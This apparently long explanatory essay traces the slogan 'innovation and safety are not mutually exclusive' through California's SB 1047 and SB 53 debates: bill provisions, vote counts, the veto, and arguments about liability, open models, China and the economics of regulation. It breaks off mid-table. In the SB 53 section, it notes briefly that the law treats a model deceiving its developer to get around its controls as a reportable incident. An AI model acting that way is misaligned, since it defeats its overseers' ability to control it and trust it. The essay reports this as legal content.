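# "Innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive": a slogan of California's AI bill fights

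## Who said it, when, and about which bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, used the line "Innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive" in 2024 to defend Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. Both men said in statements that California could protect the public and keep its AI industry growing, in words similar enough that it is easy to attribute one man's to the other.

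Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. Many of those companies are headquartered in or near Wiener's district.

Wiener is still a state senator, but in November 2026 San Francisco elected him to the US House seat that Nancy Pelosi gives up in January, according to Torrez and Seldon's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (2026). Pelosi had been one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, and she endorsed Wiener's rival, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

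### SB 1047

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. From the start, it identified models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the total for the training run, though some press accounts mistakenly described it as a speed. Wiener's office estimated in its February press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that a run of that size would cost over $100 million and produce a system well beyond any then in existence.

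At that stage the dollar figure only explained the computing threshold, but by summer it had become a second condition. On 1 July, Wiener wrote to a startup incubator and a venture capital firm that were campaigning against the bill. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he stressed that a model had to meet both conditions to be covered: 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in training cost. Because computation gets cheaper, the second condition could exempt models that met the first. A training run of 10^26 operations that cost $60 million, for example, would have fallen outside the bill.

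Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) describes these harms as mass casualties from new biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or more than $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or through cybercrime. The shutdown duty applied only to copies still in the developer's possession. Wiener cited this limit whenever someone claimed the bill banned open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

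SB 1047 set further duties for developers once a model was in use. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Third parties would conduct the audits, checking whether the developer had complied. The bill also protected whistleblowers at the AI companies and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Wiener regularly pointed to CalCompute as the innovation half of the package.

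Enforcement belonged to the state Attorney General, and this is the part that changed most in the legislature. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* has the details of the August rewrite:

- A planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared.
- Lying to the state became a civil matter where it had been a criminal one.
- Developers now owed "reasonable care", a familiar standard in common law, in place of "reasonable assurance".
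- A company that fine-tuned an existing model for less than $10 million owed nothing under the bill.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only after actual harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED, for its article *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom in a year of heavy budget deficits. He also said he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak. Under the amended bill, a developer whose violation caused death or injury still faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That maximum was at least $10 million for any covered model.

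Sources give different vote counts for the bill, and the legislature's own list of actions is the best source. The list, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day. Wiener's press releases give 49–15 and 29–9. News reports from the night of the Assembly vote are further off, with Ghaffary (2024) giving 41–9. Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call as long as the result stands, which probably explains most of the variation in the Assembly counts.

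That list also roughly tracks how the politics changed. The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Three months later, after several rounds of amendments had softened the bill, nine senators voted against it. In between, large investors, several AI companies and a group of California Democrats in Congress had come out against it. Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the final vote, complaining that it sorted models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

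### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised further study and convened a working group on frontier models. It was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Pelosi had cited by name as an authority against the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote his new bill around those recommendations.

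SB 53 keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the test of training cost with a test of company size. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, describing how they assess and handle catastrophic risks. Developers must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law's list of these incidents includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million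 for each violation.

CalCompute survived too, though only as a planning effort. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes a consortium that will draw up a framework for creating the computing cluster.

SB 53 drops the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest: third-party audits, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and liability for the harm a model does. A developer breaks this law by failing to publish, failing to report, making false statements or ignoring its own plan. If it does none of those things and its model still contributes to a disaster, the Attorney General cannot sue under SB 53, and any claim has to rest on other law. In a September 2025 press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments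 into law. Wiener had said nearly the same of SB 1047 a year before, though the description fits SB 53 better.

The changes in content brought SB 53 more support from AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supported SB 1047 only cautiously but endorsed SB 53, and Meta called SB 53 a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed it.

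### The wording, by date

Almost every dated use of the line comes from the four months before the SB 1047 veto, and nearly always Wiener was answering somebody.

On 20 May 2024, after some weeks of hostile social media posts about SB 1047, Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He wrote that he wanted a proposal that fostered both innovation and the safe development of frontier models, adding, "The two goals are not mutually exclusive; indeed, they complement one another." The Senate passed the bill the next day. In the July letter to the investors, Wiener answered Y Combinator's call for a "balanced approach" by saying that SB 1047 already was one, since it would "foster both innovation and safety".

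The sentence appears in its familiar form by 11 August. Four days earlier, Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had sent Wiener a critical letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Wiener made the point twice in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote in the opening paragraph that the goals of innovation and public safety "are not mutually exclusive" and are "complementary". Near the end he wrote, "I firmly believe that innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive," and immediately offered CalCompute as evidence.

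The Assembly's appropriations committee passed an amended version of the bill on 15 August. Wiener's statement on the changes, as THE Journal quoted it, began, "We can advance both innovation and safety; the two are not mutually exclusive."

Pelosi's statement against the bill followed on 16 August. The Voice of San Francisco printed long extracts from Wiener's answer, in which he said that every large AI lab had already promised to run the tests the bill required. Another sentence attributed to him begins "I reject the false claim that in order to innovate" and goes on to deny that the public must leave safety to technology companies and their investors. It probably comes from this exchange, but the extracts do not include it, so its date and exact wording remain unconfirmed.

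A week or so later, with the Assembly vote approaching, Wiener told KQED that "Innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive" and that "the public wants us to do both". After the vote, he told KQED he was grateful to his colleagues for understanding the point. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* follows the line with "They complement each other." His press releases that week used a softer version, "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand", which appears in both *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the release on the Senate vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

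These variants commit Wiener to different claims, though I suspect most listeners took them as interchangeable. The August statement on the amendments claims only that it is possible to have both innovation and safety, which hardly anyone in the dispute denied. When Wiener wrote that the two goals "complement one another", he was claiming that safety rules actually help innovation, which is much stronger and needs evidence. And when he told KQED that providing the benefits of AI while reducing its risks was exactly what SB 1047 did, he was claiming that this particular bill would add safety without hindering innovation much. Legislators have to judge that last claim when they vote, but the famous sentence by itself supports only the first.

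The slogan may predate the May letter. "Not mutually exclusive" is a stock expression in arguments over all kinds of regulation, and Wiener had been pairing safety with innovation since at least February, when his office announced a bill to ensure safe development and "support AI innovation". The bill's formal title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, also pairs them, but the February release does not contain the slogan itself.

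### What Newsom said

The confusion over attribution comes from the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Wiener spoke that day of a responsibility to "support that innovation while putting in place commonsense guardrails", and both KQED and the governor's own press release attribute the words to him. The layout of the release may have caused the mix-up, because each speaker's name appears below the quotation, so the last name before Wiener's statement is Newsom's. The unsigned text at the top of the release also uses "commonsense guardrails", which adds to the confusion.

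In his statement, Newsom said California had proven that "we can establish regulations to protect our communities" while making sure that the AI industry "continues to thrive". He added, "This legislation strikes that balance." The statement does not include the exact line about innovation and safety, and KQED does not quote him using it either.

I think the two wordings differ in meaning, even if neither man intended much by it. Striking a balance between innovation and safety implies that more of one may mean less of the other, whereas Wiener had spent the previous summer saying that the two complement each other. At the signing he sounded more like the governor, speaking of supporting innovation and putting guardrails in place. An ally, Sneha Revanur, came closest to the old slogan. She founded Encode AI, a youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53 and, under an earlier name, sponsored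 SB 1047. She told KQED that California had shown "it's possible to lead on AI safety without stifling progress".

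## The argument that safety rules and innovation support each other

The weakest of Wiener's three claims is the possibility claim, that a state can have both innovation and safety. It is nearly always true, because one workable arrangement is enough to make it true, but it is not evidence for or against a particular bill. Newsom accepted the claim even though he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he then asked his working group for "workable guardrails", according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

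Wiener was not alone in making the complement claim, that safety rules help innovation. The head of the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network, who supported SB 53, said in the same press release that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. The bill claim, that a particular bill adds safety with little burden, can be true even if the bill slows innovation slightly, so Wiener never needed the complement claim to justify a vote, though he often made it. His arguments about public trust and legal clarity were meant to support the complement claim. When he pointed to the companies' existing promises, or to how few companies the bill covered, he was arguing that the burden would be small.

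### Public trust

Wiener argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that if an AI model helped to cause a disaster, the public might turn against the whole industry, which could then lose its "license to experiment". A law that prevented such a disaster would therefore protect innovation too.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener gave the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. He said Cruise had to cease operations after a single collision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise halted its driverless service across the country. Cruise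 was still trying to come back when Wiener wrote his letter, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and folded what remained into its work on driver assistance.

The case fits the argument less well than Wiener's brief mention suggests. The department said it acted partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. The case therefore supports incident reporting, which both bills required, more than testing before release. The distrust was also mostly limited to Cruise. Its main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

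This matters because a company that would be ruined by its own accident already has a strong reason to be careful. Wiener's argument works only if the damage spreads to companies that did nothing wrong, since a careless developer would ignore the harm to them. Nuclear power is a better precedent than robotaxis. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. An AI catastrophe on the scale Wiener had in mind could plausibly do the same to AI companies. But no Italian safety rule could have prevented Chernobyl, and a California law can protect the industry only from accidents by developers it can regulate.

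### Promises made binding

In 2023 the largest labs promised the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and in May 2024 they made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. Wiener argued that a law requiring such tests would therefore add little to their burden. It would also protect careful labs from rivals that skip testing. Without it, a lab that spends two months on testing loses ground to those rivals, so each lab may cut back even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested. According to the open letter, growing investment would increase this pressure.

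There is some evidence that competition puts pressure on companies to relax their safety measures. OpenAI has said that it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Adam Billen, of the advocacy group Encode AI, cited that policy in TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025). Billen said that companies were already doing what SB 53 requires, but that some had begun to skimp on it.

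One objection is that a law can make people safer only by requiring more than companies already do, which would burden them. Wiener's best reply is that the burden changes over time. A binding promise is almost no burden while a company means to keep it. The promise becomes a burden, and the law starts to add safety, only when the company would rather break it. The light burden of compliance in 2024 was therefore a poor guide to how heavy the same duties might become if companies were competing more closely.

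SB 1047 also went beyond what the labs had promised. They had agreed to test their models, but not to be sued by the state if they tested badly and a disaster followed. On a podcast with two legal scholars, Wiener himself described the bill as "a liability law" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). He also complained that the heads of the labs had promised in Washington and Seoul to test for safety, and said of his attempt to write that promise into statute, "now they all hate that". The liability probably explains much of their opposition.

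SB 53 dropped the liability, which removed some of the protection for careful labs. The largest developers must write a safety plan, implement it and comply with it, according to an Assembly analysis published by the California Legislature (2025). Wiener therefore understated their duties when he told Frazier and colleagues that a company without a safety policy could comply by saying so and accepting the embarrassment. But each company decides what its plan contains, and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The plan can apparently include a clause like OpenAI's, which would let the company lower its standards to match a rival's while still following its plan. SB 53 makes it risky for a company to abandon its safeguards secretly, but does much less to stop several companies from lowering theirs openly.

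### Who has to pay

Wiener's simplest argument was that the bill would impose no obligations on startups. When he wrote the July letter, no publicly released model, from a startup or anyone else, had reached even the bill's computing threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with a safety law costs a developer $2 million, whatever the size of its model. That is 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run and 2% of a $100 million run, but 40% of a startup's $5 million run, enough to end the project. Whether the rule is a negligible expense or a barrier to entry therefore depends on the threshold at which it applies. Under SB 1047's $100 million cost test, the burden in this example could never exceed 2% of the training cost. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $2 million would be less than 0.4% of a company's revenue for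 the year.

The flat $2 million is a convenient assumption that fits paperwork and audits better than delay. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, delaying it by a month to finish testing costs fifty times the compliance budget. Neither bill made developers wait for the state's permission to release a model, but SB 1047 required them to test first, and the time that takes could easily matter more than the fees.

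Opponents also doubted that companies could tell whether the bill applied to them. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), an August letter from eight business and policy groups, pointed out that the bill valued a training run at the "average market prices of cloud compute", although large customers negotiate private discounts and no reliable average exists. The letter also objected that a state agency could revise the definition of a covered model. Both complaints are reasonable, but the pricing problem would have affected only developers spending near $100 million on a single run, not a company spending $5 million.

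The more serious weakness is that a threshold lowers the cost of a law by exempting some developers, and the law then does nothing to make their models safer. Under SB 1047, falling computing prices would in time have exempted models just as dangerous as the ones the bill first covered. Under SB 53's revenue test, a company with billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the lighter duties.

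### Clearer duties

Someone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under California's general negligence law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care. Courts have barely begun to work out how that duty applies to AI. Wiener argued in the open letter that SB 1047 would make the duty clearer than it was under existing law, by requiring developers to test for specified harms and by referring them to industry practice and to guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. If he was right, the bill could have helped innovation directly, since a company can invest with more confidence when it knows what the law requires.

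Y Combinator disagreed, warning that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges". Wiener responded by asking for better wording. The August amendments did not help his case, because they made "reasonable care" the bill's standard, a phrase he had criticised as vague in May. NIST's guidance on testing for dangerous misuse was also still a draft. Wiener admitted this in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, but argued that lawmakers who wait for finished standards will never pass anything. That is a fair defence of acting early, but he was conceding that the clarity was still to come. The bill also left ordinary negligence suits in place, so developers would have had to meet a new standard as well as the existing one.

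SB 53 is much clearer, mainly because it requires less. A developer can easily tell whether it has published a plan or reported an incident on time. But SB 53 does not specify how careful a developer must be to win a negligence case, although courts may eventually look at the published plans to see what careful developers normally do.

### CalCompute

The case for CalCompute, the innovation half of Wiener's package, is that startups and university researchers who cannot afford enough computing time could attempt more. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) compared computing power to a highway system and argued that a public supply would reduce the power of the technology giants.

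CalCompute is weak evidence that safety rules and innovation support each other, however, because the legislature could build the cluster without regulating anyone. At most, it could make the package as a whole better for innovation, and only if someone builds it. The groups that wrote to Newsom in August 2024 complained that amendments had already reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study", which "may never see the light of day".

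So far they have been right. SB 53 provides for a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design the cluster, report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. That provision takes effect only "upon an appropriation", so even the consortium does not legally exist until the legislature funds it. Wiener said on the podcast that more than one University of California campus wanted to host the cluster, but the state still had to find the funding. He said the law at least got "our foot in the door".

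There is no sign that the legislature has funded CalCompute. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a $351.7 billion budget without listing CalCompute among its spending items. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for late May has five items for the Government Operations Agency, which would house the consortium, and none of them is CalCompute. Either document could leave out a small sum, but a volunteer group that follows the project closely also stated on its website, in *Primary Documents*, that the legislature had appropriated nothing. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed the deadline but no report.

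The volunteers' nonprofit, which is also named CalCompute but is not a state agency, set out to write the report itself and asked donors for $13,700, mostly to rent computing power. On 1 December 2026, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* reported that a consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. It is unclear whether the consortium is the official body or the volunteers, whose plan covers the same subjects. Either way, the work is still an assessment, and California has no CalCompute cluster for startups to use.

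Californians may also get public computing through plans that don't depend on a safety law. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million next year to develop their own AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026).

### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have argued about a version of this claim for three decades, mostly in debates about pollution. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt companies to innovate, and that the savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. They reasoned that pollution is often wasted material, and that busy managers overlook ways to waste less until a rule forces them to look.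 They wrote that for this to work, regulators should keep uncertainty to a minimum and let companies choose their own methods.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). They doubted that companies routinely miss profitable improvements until a regulator intervenes, and thought the savings were small compared with the costs. Later work separated two versions of the hypothesis that the original debate had not distinguished. The weak version holds only that regulation stimulates some innovation, while the strong version holds that the regulated companies end up better off.

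The evidence for the weak version is fairly good. Stefan Ambec and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) and found clear support for the weak version but mixed results for the strong one. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules encourage cleaner technology, but the gains do not appear to cover the costs to the regulated companies. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb pooled 103 studies in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018). The most common result was no statistically significant effect, and positive effects were more likely for regions or countries than for companies.

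These findings fit the bill claim better than the complement claim. They suggest that moderate rules often do little measurable harm to competitiveness, and that much of the innovation they stimulate is in whatever the rules reward. For AI, that might mean better testing and monitoring tools, but possibly less research in other areas.

In one well-known case, AI safety work proved commercially valuable. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. No law required this work, and SB 53 would not have prompted it. The law lets companies choose their methods, as Porter and van der Linde recommended, but requiring companies to publish a plan gives engineers few new problems to solve.

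## The argument that the rules would cost innovation and help China

Wiener's opponents argued that SB 1047 would burden developers heavily and protect the public very little, but few denied that safety and innovation can coexist. Several also raised competition with China, since a rule that slows American developers only slightly could still be a mistake if Chinese developers are close behind.

### Vague duties and legal risk

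Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case in a letter of 2 August replying to Wiener's July letter. One of its complaints was that developers could not know in advance what the bill required. The version then before the legislature called for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which it defined only as something short of certainty. A company officer also had to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise officers to list every conceivable danger, which would protect the officers but give the state little information.

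The letter also objected that the duties began too early. American law mostly regulates technology companies once they sell something, and their contracts with customers often block negligence claims over purely financial losses. SB 1047 imposed duties before training started, including on models that nobody would ever sell.

Much of the letter was out of date by the time the legislature voted. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and the phrase "reasonable assurance", and the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, as the firm had wanted. The complaint about vagueness held up better. The final bill listed factors for a court to consider in judging a developer's care, such as the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, but called them "relevant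 but not conclusive". A lab could therefore do everything its competitors did and still be found liable. Negligence law works much the same way in other industries, but the penalties here were unusually large. On a $1 billion training run, the maximum would have been about $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

Lofgren doubted that the science was ready. In her letter of 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats published, she pointed out that developers had no standardised test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She went too far in saying that the bill required companies to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist, since the final text required them only to "consider" it. But without accepted tests, developers could not be sure that a court would find their own tests good enough.

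She also thought the bill targeted the wrong risks, because discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm while mass casualties remained hypothetical. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the legislature was considering some 30 other AI bills, several of which addressed the harms she had listed.

### Open models

Small companies can build on advanced models largely because bigger companies give some away. Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, warned that the restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI, according to CalChamber, the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete.

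The worry about deletion was misplaced, because the shutdown duty ended once a copy left the developer's possession.

The worry about liability is better founded. The bill required developers to test how other people might modify a model and to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or repair a safeguard after release, but a company that has published the model's weights can do neither. The bill held both kinds of release to the same standard, which would have been harder for open releases to meet.

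That burden would have been serious only for models with dangerous capabilities, whose open release is also the hardest to defend. Lofgren's disagreement with Wiener on this point was mostly about timing. She accepted that the risks of such models might one day justify the precaution, but thought the evidence did not yet support it. She cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

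### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued instead that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned innovation but did not mention China or companies leaving the state.

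In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener retorted that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both complaints can be true, since a size threshold can include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But they are hard to fix together, because extending the bill to small models would have burdened the startups that opponents wanted to protect.

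Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that regulating uses instead would come too late to stop a catastrophic one, because people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use once it is available. He added that such rules would probably burden small companies more, because every business that deploys AI would have to follow them. He also doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote, noting that the governor had earlier warned of the bill's "chilling effect".

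Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 supports that doubt, because that bill uses the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. The liability and the testing duties, which SB 53 dropped, seem a more likely reason for the veto than the threshold.

With those gone, critics of SB 53 complained more that a state had passed it. Omaar (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, granted that the same provisions in a federal law could have been "genuine progress", but argued that a state law fragments the national market. Fortune (2025) reported that Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not navigate. Different rules in every state would be costly, but states that copied one another would add much less cost, and SB 53's main duties already don't apply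 to most startups.

### Would companies leave California?

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI (2024) quoted her in its letter of 21 August and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would also leave the state.

Wiener had already answered this in July, writing in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill, like the state's privacy law, covered any developer "doing business in California", wherever it was based. A lab that moved to Austin would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

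Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such condition. The firm concluded that the bill unlawfully reached companies with no connection to California, but also that companies could escape it by moving away. The second conclusion, which is somewhat at odds with the first, depends on courts' presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Unless the bill clearly said otherwise, a judge might decide that SB 1047 did not cover a model trained in Texas.

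Wiener repeated his claim to Lofgren on 11 August and again ten days later in his answer to OpenAI, which PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. The final text does not support him, because it defines a developer as a "person that performs the initial training of a covered model" and does not mention doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording. California's privacy law makes doing business in the state an explicit condition, so Wiener could easily have had similar language added.

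The firm's conclusion that developers could simply move away was less convincing. The bill did not exempt out-of-state developers, and several of its duties applied when a developer made a model available to the public or to customers. A Texas company that sells a model to Californians is arguably making it available in California. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide the question, but one might have enforced those duties while rejecting the ones that applied before training, such as writing a safety protocol. Moving could then have spared a company some of its obligations, but only after expensive litigation. Wiener was probably closer to the truth about the practical result, though he gave the wrong reason for it.

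Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies do leave, citing Tesla's move to Texas and California's rank of ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023. Wiener replied that people had also predicted an exodus over the privacy law, and that it never came. Neither side had much evidence about AI labs in particular.

The opponents had a better example in Europe, where Meta and Apple had just announced that they would hold back some AI products because of EU regulation. This shows that companies will sometimes give up a large market, at least for a while. But Apple was objecting to a competition law for big technology platforms, not a safety rule. Withholding a product would also have helped less in California, because a lab that trained its models there would still have had to meet the requirements that applied before release.

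### What studies of other regulations found

There is good evidence that some regulations reduce innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studies French labour law, which imposes many obligations on companies once they reach 50 employees. The share of companies that innovate fell sharply just below that size, and those companies also responded less to growth in demand for their products. A successful invention would push them past 50 employees, so inventing was worth less to them. Using a model fitted to the data, the paper estimates that the rules lowered total innovation by about 5.4%.

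Two studies of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, found larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture funding in the EU and the US. After the law took effect, European startups closed 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. Some of that money may have moved to American startups, in which case the comparison exaggerates the total loss.

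These numbers do not apply directly to California's bills. The GDPR covered a lone programmer with a free app as well as Google, and a fixed compliance cost can easily exceed what a small app earns. The French effect came from the many companies with close to 50 employees, which could realistically choose to stay small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and none would turn away revenue just to stay below SB 53's $500 million threshold. A developer might have kept a training run to $95 million to avoid SB 1047's $100 million threshold, but falling behind competitors would probably have cost it more than complying.

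The venture funding study is more relevant because investors react to rules they expect a company to face later. A startup that hopes to build frontier models has to raise billions before it earns much. Uncertain liability under SB 1047 could have made that harder, but SB 53 gives investors much less reason to worry.

### The China claim

By July 2024, opponents were already saying that SB 1047 could let China take the lead, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time for new burdens. The investor Vinod Khosla made the argument most bluntly in a newspaper op-ed, *How a California bill could have national implications* (Khosla Ventures), where he argued that advanced AI in Chinese hands was a much larger danger than "the small probabilities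 of sentient AI". That phrase described the bill poorly, because the bill concerned weapons and cyberattacks and did not depend on sentience.

OpenAI claimed more narrowly that a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over "countries like China". It was arguing about who should regulate, and accepted that some rules might help. In 2025, the R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* likewise called for a light federal law that would override most state rules, and linked the issue to the race with China.

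Wiener never really answered the claim in his main letters. Neither *An Open Letter to the AI Community* nor his July and August replies to critics mention China. He came closest when he told OpenAI that testing would strengthen national security. He could also have pointed out that SB 1047 required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a frontier model. If Chinese hackers stole an American model's weights, the theft could quickly erase that model's lead.

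His ally Adam Billen of Encode AI was more direct. He told TechCrunch in October 2025 that bills like SB 53 would not stop the US from beating China, and that it was intellectually dishonest to say they would. He said people who cared about the race would push for export controls on advanced chips. The New Republic accused the industry's allies of inconsistency for opposing regulation in the name of the race while supporting chip sales to China. That inconsistency may tell us something about their motives, but it doesn't make their claim false. Billen's point about priorities is more useful because it raises the question of how much a safety law could affect the race.

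A California law could help China if it led developers to move abroad, American companies to release models later, or users to switch to Chinese models.

The rules are unlikely to push AI labs to China. Andreessen Horowitz named China among the places that could attract developers, but a lab that moves from San Francisco to Texas remains American, and one that moved to China would face American chip controls.

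Delay is a more serious possibility. If American developers lead by *N* months and a rule delays their releases by *d* months, they lose roughly *d*/*N* of their lead.

Most estimates of *N* compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This comparison is a rough stand-in for the gap between the two countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It could overstate the American lead if a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed.

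Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

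| Estimated lead | Two-week delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 12.5% | 25% | 75% |
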